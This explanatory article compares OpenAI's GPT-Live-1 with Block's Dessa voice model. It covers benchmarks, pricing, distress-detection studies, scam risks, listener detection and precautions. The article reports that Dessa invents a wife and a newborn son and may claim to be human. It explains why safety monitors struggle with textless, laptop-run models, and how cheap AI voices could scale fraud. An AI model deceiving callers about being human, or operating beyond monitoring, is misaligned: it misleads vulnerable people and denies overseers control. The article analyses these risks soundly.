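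Tau3 comes from a family of tests in which voice agents help simulated customers. One part covers airlines, shops and telecoms, and another has 97 banking tasks that require the agent to look up information.

GPT-Live-1 took first place when paired with GPT-6 Astra at medium reasoning effort. The ranking is good evidence for the combination, but it doesn't separate the voice model's contribution from Astra's. In July, OpenAI had reported that GPT-Live-1 beat Advanced Voice Mode on the telecom tasks in OpenAI's own version of the test, which used a modified simulated customer.

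Speak's result is the most relevant to the patient who pauses after "Thursday". People learning a language hesitate often, so a turn detector that relies on silence tends to interrupt them. A reduction of almost 80% would turn 50 interruptions into about 10. But a tutor that waited longer before every reply would also interrupt less, so the figure would be more informative alongside the tutor's response time.

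Another customer, Yelp, reported better handling of restaurant calls and said callers now speak in fuller, more natural sentences. If that holds up, a voice system's timing affects how people talk to it as well as how pleasant they find it. OpenAI chose to publish both of these early customers' results, so other businesses may see smaller gains.

### How it compares with Dessa

Dessa's knowledge comes entirely from recorded speech, by Block's account, while GPT-Live-1's comes from a broad mix of data. OpenAI's *GPT-Live 1* lists the model's knowledge cutoff as 31 July 2025, but it can delegate questions about later events to another model that searches the web. To learn about a new event, Dessa would presumably need further training on new recordings of people discussing it.

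GPT-Live-1 can also rely on the model behind it to use a clinic's booking system, search files, run code or control a computer. Hall reports that ChatGPT Voice has worked with users' email, calendars and Slack since September. Block has not shown Dessa using any tools.

Dessa chooses its own voice and personality, according to Block. ChatGPT has nine set voices, and the API adds 21 more across seven languages. Developers can also create a voice from a written description or an approved recording. They use written instructions to set how often the model says "mhmm", how long it waits and whether it may interrupt. One of OpenAI's examples asks for eight to twelve small reactions in half a minute. A clinic will probably prefer this control to a receptionist that makes up details, such as a newborn son.

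OpenAI says instructions can encourage the model to stop when someone interrupts, but can't set exactly when it stops. It may keep talking briefly, so a developer who needs guaranteed silence has to stop the playback.

GPT-Live-1 runs on OpenAI's servers, whereas Block says Dessa can run on a laptop. That could keep conversations private on the user's machine. This is Dessa's clearest practical advantage if the released model performs as well as it does in the clips.

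OpenAI charges developers $0.05 a minute for the voice layer throughout a session, including silences. The reasoning model and its tools cost extra. A clinic with 200 five-minute calls a day would pay $50 a day for the voice layer alone. Block has not announced a price for Dessa. Someone running it on a suitable laptop might pay little more than the cost of electricity, but only if Block allows this at little or no charge.

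Anyone with a ChatGPT account can talk to a GPT-Live model. Developers can buy access to GPT-Live-1, with a limit of 25 to 500 simultaneous conversations depending on their account. Any researcher can therefore test how GPT-Live-1 responds to tone, which only Block and its invited researchers can do with Dessa.

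## Block's safety argument and its critics

Safety is one of Block's three reasons for building Dessa. Block gives the example of a voice AI that keeps talking because it can't tell that the user is badly hurt, and presents Dessa as a step towards fixing that. Critics worry that a humanlike voice, though it may reassure a patient, may also help a fraudster or lead a lonely user to rely on a program.

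A developer could build a system that detects pain in a caller's voice but replies in a plainly artificial voice. Block's example therefore supports making AI better at listening, but gives little reason to make it sound human. At most, a natural voice might encourage callers to speak more freely, which would make distress easier to detect.

### Missed distress

Block doesn't cite a real case of a voice AI ignoring someone in pain, but controlled tests support the first part of its claim. The models that Li and colleagues tested couldn't tell from a neutral sentence whether the speaker was in pain. Giving them 20 labelled recordings of the same speaker barely helped. The best score was 54.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. With these examples, Gemini 3.5 Flash reported pain in 66% of recordings, up from under 1%, but it reported pain just as often when the speaker was not in pain.

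Voice assistants can also fail a user who has described the problem in words. In *Not the Same Protector*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave four assistants the same account of a fight that left the speaker in tears and with injuries that included a bump on the forehead. They entered the account into each assistant's app 30 times as text and 30 times as speech, then counted the replies that told the user to get medical care.

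| Assistant | Advised medical care, text | Advised medical care, voice | Median words, text | Median words, voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 30 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 217 | 76 |
| Gemini | 30 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 404 | 44 |
| GPT | 30 of 30 | 21 of 30 | 118 | 113 |
| Grok | 30 of 30 | 10 of 30 | 388 | 42 |

The advice to seek medical care was missing from 39 of the 120 spoken replies. This omission mattered because British guidance tells anyone with concerns after a head injury to seek medical advice immediately, however minor the injury seems. Shorter replies explain some of the drop from text to voice, but GPT's spoken replies were about as long as its text ones. Grok expressed sympathy in all 30 of its spoken replies but recommended medical care in only ten.

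A transcript of the account would have contained everything the assistant needed, so this isn't quite the failure Block describes. When Lee and colleagues sent the account directly to the companies' models rather than through the apps, every reply recommended medical care. The apps used different models, so the cause is unclear, but failure to detect tone can't be the whole explanation. The study also used only one scenario, with acted distress, and collected GPT's replies through an interface designed for tasks rather than ordinary chat.

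Text models have a similar problem. *DistressBench* (2026) tested 25 of them on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, written by clinicians and crisis counsellors. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it still left out at least one step the clinicians had specified, such as directing the user to a particular crisis service.

Distress is also often clear from the words. In one therapy session in *CBT-Audio* (2026), a patient speaks in a low voice, with many pauses, about feeling stupid and avoiding people. Three models gave the same distress rating whichever form of the session they received, because the words and the voice both conveyed the distress. Better detection of vocal cues would help most with people who hide their distress or don't mention it.

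Mangla found that leading systems acted better on emotional speech than on a transcript, as long as they had instructions for it. This is the closest evidence that hearing distress improves a reply. None of these studies measured whether real people in distress benefited from an AI system hearing their voice.

Detecting emotion in speech could even do harm. Li and colleagues warn that an automated pain assessment might dismiss patients whose pain isn't clearly audible. If the clinic patient said "it really hurts" calmly, a system that gave too much weight to tone might treat the call as routine, while one with only the transcript would rely on the words.

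Hussein (2026), in *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation*, proposes a stricter way to test such systems. Clinicians would decide in advance which failures are critical, such as missing a danger sign, and a good average score could not make up for one. Hussein calls the framework an untested proposal. It would suit Block's claim well because it would test whether a warning sign in a patient's speech leads to the patient getting help.

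### The robotic voice as a warning

Croucher, a senior editor at Newsweek, makes the opposing case. He writes that "for decades, a robotic voice was a safety feature" because people who heard it knew at once that it wasn't a person. He accepts that a natural voice might make a health hotline easier for elderly people to use and give lonely people some comfort. But the warmth that reassures an elderly caller could also make her less wary when a criminal is using the voice.

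Croucher's most interesting argument is that AI removes scammers' need to filter for gullible victims, because it can talk to everyone. In a 2012 Microsoft Research paper, Cormac Herley asked why email scammers tell such unlikely stories. Sending an email costs almost nothing, but answering a reply takes time, so a scammer gains from a story that only the most gullible will answer.

Suppose 1,000 people would respond to a believable story and each conversation takes half an hour. A scammer would need 500 hours to talk to them all, or about three months of full-time work. At the $0.05 a minute that OpenAI charges for its voice layer, the same conversations would cost $1,500, plus the cost of any reasoning. OpenAI's monitoring might stop these conversations, but there may be nobody monitoring a model that runs on the scammer's laptop.

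Croucher's examples are less relevant to Dessa. In 2025 an impostor used an AI imitation of Marco Rubio's voice to leave messages for politicians, including three foreign ministers. Before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, voters received calls using an imitation of Joe Biden's voice, which the consultant behind it said cost $150 to make. In both cases, someone copied a known voice and played a prepared message. Block says that nobody steers Dessa and that it picks its own voice, so in its present form it would be a poor tool for impersonating a specific person.

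Dessa might also be bad at deception. Laidlaw (2026), in *Twitter founder's new talking bot nails human speech*, a column for Blaze Media, found the voice impressive but the bot "kind of dumb" once it had to decide what to say. A scammer needs a system that can tell a consistent story and steer the victim towards a payment. PersonaPlex, which developers can already give a role and a voice, seems better suited to that than Dessa. A later version of Dessa that followed instructions would be more useful to both clinics and scammers.

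The team faced this question in 2019, when the original Dessa startup built a convincing imitation of the podcaster Joe Rogan, withheld the model, and warned that such technology could help someone impersonate a politician.

### Whether listeners can tell

A robotic voice protects people only if they can recognise it, and AI voices were already hard to recognise before Dessa. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes a large online experiment in English and Mandarin in which listeners spotted fake speech about 73% of the time. Hearing examples first improved their accuracy only slightly. In a 2025 study by Barrington and colleagues, also covered in the survey, people correctly judged whether a voice was AI-generated only about 60% of the time. They thought a cloned voice and the original speaker were the same person about 80% of the time.

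*Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) tested listeners with 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls. They did worse than chance, often mistaking AI voices for human ones and human voices for AI. Many relied on hesitations, pauses and changes of tone, all of which Dessa learned to produce. The FBI's advice to listen for odd tone and word choice, which Croucher quotes, will therefore become less useful. He prefers the FBI's other suggestion, that families agree on a secret word.

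Even a listener who does better than chance gets little protection if AI calls are rare. Suppose 5 of every 100 calls come from an AI and the listener judges 60% of each kind correctly. The listener will spot 3 of the 5 AI calls but also suspect 38 of the 95 human callers. Only 3 of those 41 suspicions, about 7%, will be right, and most people would soon stop acting on them.

Conversation is a harder test for an AI than a short clip. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 2,968 human judgments of dialogues involving nine speech-to-speech systems and 28 people. No system passed as human. The systems understood what people said well enough, but their delivery, emotional expression and persona made them recognizable as machines. These are the weaknesses Block set out to fix, so Dessa might do better, although the study didn't include it.

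A voice that fails such a test can still be harmful. The judges knew to look for machines, whereas someone who answers an unexpected call from "the bank" is probably thinking about their money.

### Dessa's invented life

In the clip about picking produce that Thurairatnam posted on X, Dessa speaks with what Caffier describes as the unmistakable cadence of an African American man. Besides the fictional job and newborn son, this Dessa claims to have a wife, also fictional, and says they are naming the boy Darius Johnson.

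A model that learns by predicting conversation may pick up other things people often say to comfort each other, such as "I had that operation too" or "I'll ring you tomorrow". These would sound kind coming from Dessa, but the first would be false, and Dessa might have no way to make the call.

A direct question such as "Are you a real person?" could be even more of a problem. In recorded conversations, people would usually answer "yes", nearly always truthfully. Dessa could learn to repeat that answer because its training data probably contains almost no honest examples of a speaker saying "No, I'm an AI".

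Text models start with a similar weakness, since people wrote most of their training data. Developers correct it with further training on examples of how an AI should describe itself. Block could do the same without text by training on recordings of people playing an AI that admits it is one. The company hasn't said whether it has done this, and the produce clip suggests that any such training was incomplete. Researchers with access to Dessa could measure the problem fairly easily by asking it in several hundred separate conversations whether it is human.

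The clip also raises a question about stereotypes. If Dessa picks a voice and a life story together, it may reproduce whatever links between accent and occupation exist in its recordings. A single clip can't show that it does, so researchers would have to ask many Dessa voices about their work and compare the answers across accents.

Reports give little detail about the public reaction. Caffier writes that readers can "likely guess the sort of replies this post got" but quotes none of them. The News International's *Jack Dorsey’s Block launches Dessa AI voice model, but users aren’t happy* (2026) describes the response to the overall launch as mixed, with some users loving the technology.

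A similar product drew more explicit criticism a few weeks later. Hill (2026), in *Critics Call Nuance Labs’ AI Avatar 'Emma' Digital Blackface*, reports a backlash against a lifelike avatar with the appearance, expressions and mannerisms of a Black woman. "Digital blackface" usually means the use of Black people's images or ways of speaking by people who aren't Black. Dessa differs in that, by Block's account, nobody chose its voice. But Block chose the recordings and Thurairatnam chose to post the clip, so people still made the decisions that brought the voice to the public.

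### Emotional reliance on a voice

A voice that laughs and sympathises could also become hard to give up. *Sesame’s AI voice is so real, it’s unsettling* (Gülen, 2025) reports that users described long and almost emotional conversations with a lifelike voice model that the startup Sesame released in 2025. These anecdotes show that some people respond strongly, but not how many do or whether it harms them.

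Better evidence comes from *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a 2025 randomised study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. It assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks through text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice. Voice users appeared less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than text users, but these advantages shrank among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice. Heavy users of every version tended to be lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable with other people.

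The study assigned the type of chatbot at random but let people decide how much to use it beyond a daily minimum, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have used it more. The voices were also versions of Advanced Voice Mode, which took turns and sounded less human than Dessa does in its clips. The results therefore don't support the idea that an expressive voice is bound to cause dependence, but they provide little evidence about a full-duplex voice that murmurs while the user talks and laughs at appropriate moments.

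When it launched GPT-Live, OpenAI said it was introducing longer-term measurement and monitoring of emotional reliance, building on its earlier research. The monitoring matters because GPT-Live-1 scored lower than its predecessor on emotional reliance in one of OpenAI's safety tests (0.82 versus 0.88, where higher is better). OpenAI calls this a slight regression and says it was not statistically significant.

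If the score is the share of acceptable replies, unacceptable ones rose from 12 to 18 in every 100. If the samples were independent, about 270 prompts per model would be enough to make this difference significant at the usual 5% level, so the test probably used fewer. There may have been no change, or a real increase that the test was too small to confirm. OpenAI chose difficult prompts on which its older models had not responded ideally, so neither figure measures how often the problem occurs in ordinary use.

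### Why safety teams want text

OpenAI's test used recordings from users who had agreed to share them. The company transcribed the audio, generated the model's response and evaluated it for safety. The published description doesn't make clear whether the model received the original audio or only the transcript. If it was the transcript, the test could not show how the model responds to a lonely user's tone, which is an odd gap in a test of emotional reliance. A second set of tests used audio input, but OpenAI wrote those prompts as text and converted them into speech.

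Text is convenient for this work because people and software can process it quickly. A clinic with 200 five-minute calls a day produces almost 17 hours of audio. With transcripts, a manager can find every mention of "chest pain" in seconds and read only those calls. Companies have also spent years building classifiers, which sort messages into categories such as self-harm or fraud, and most of these work on text.

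Text also helps with training and control. OpenAI says it used the same infrastructure to train the GPT-Live models to respond safely as it uses for its flagship models. Block presumably can't train Dessa on written examples of good refusals, or give it a page of written rules, without first turning them into speech.

The obvious reply is that the conversation can be transcribed outside the speech model. Block could run a speech recogniser beside Dessa, transcribe both speakers and send the transcript to any existing classifier, much as OpenAI produces transcripts of GPT-Live conversations. Block objects to text that comes between the user and the answer, but this transcript would be made for review, and the patient's voice would still reach Dessa directly.

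However, one weakness of a transcript made on the side is that it comes after the sound. A model like Moshi predicts its words slightly before the sound, so software could check them before the user hears anything. With a textless model, a recogniser has nothing to transcribe until the model has produced the sound. If Dessa began to recommend a dangerous dose, the system would have to either delay all of Dessa's speech long enough to check it, which would spoil the timing of the conversation, or interrupt after the user had heard some of the advice.

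A transcript also leaves out tone, which matters to a reviewer as much as to the model that answers. "Thursday is fine" looks like a successful booking even if the patient sounded upset. A reviewer would also miss a reply that reads as harmless but sounded mocking or flirtatious. Recognisers tend to make more mistakes on emotional speech, so transcripts may be least accurate for the calls that most need checking. A company can reduce these problems by keeping the audio of suspicious calls for a person to hear, though this means storing more recordings of people in vulnerable moments.

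### Precautions at OpenAI and Block

OpenAI released GPT-Live to the public with several layers of protection, while Block's main precaution so far has been not to release Dessa publicly.

| Precaution | GPT-Live | Dessa |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Anyone with a ChatGPT account | A small group of safety researchers |
| Voices | Preset voices in ChatGPT, with safeguards against imitating real people | Dessa picks its own |
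| Watermark | In supported audio since 31 July 2026 | None announced |
| Checks during a conversation | On what the user and the model say | None announced |
| Testing by outsiders | Before launch | Invited by Block |

The checks on GPT-Live run during the conversation. If they detect something unsafe, the system can steer or interrupt the reply, play a spoken warning, show sources of help on the screen or end the conversation. In higher-risk cases involving possible self-harm, OpenAI may also notify a teenager's parents if they have linked their accounts. Before launch, internal and external testers tried to provoke bad behaviour with these system-level protections switched off. Their early findings led OpenAI to concentrate on sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm.

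Preset voices make it harder to impersonate a particular person, but they don't help a listener recognize that the speaker is an AI. A watermark can, in principle, make this detectable. OpenAI uses Google's SynthID, which hides a signal in the audio that software can detect but people can't hear. OpenAI's public verification tool can identify supported audio files, which could help a journalist who receives a suspicious recording. It wouldn't help an elderly woman during a phone call unless her phone company checked the call for her. A missing watermark also doesn't show that a voice is human, since a scammer can use a model that doesn't add one.

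Most of OpenAI's protections depend on running the model on its own servers. If Block released Dessa to run on laptops, it would have no direct way to monitor conversations or end a dangerous call. It could build a watermark and safety checks into the software, though a determined user might remove them. Restricted access is a stronger protection than any of these while it lasts, but Block could not easily restore that restriction once people had copies of the model.

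Caffier reported on 24 October that Block had already given some safety researchers access to Dessa. None of them appears to have published findings by early December, about six weeks after the launch. Block hasn't named the researchers or said whether they are free to publish.
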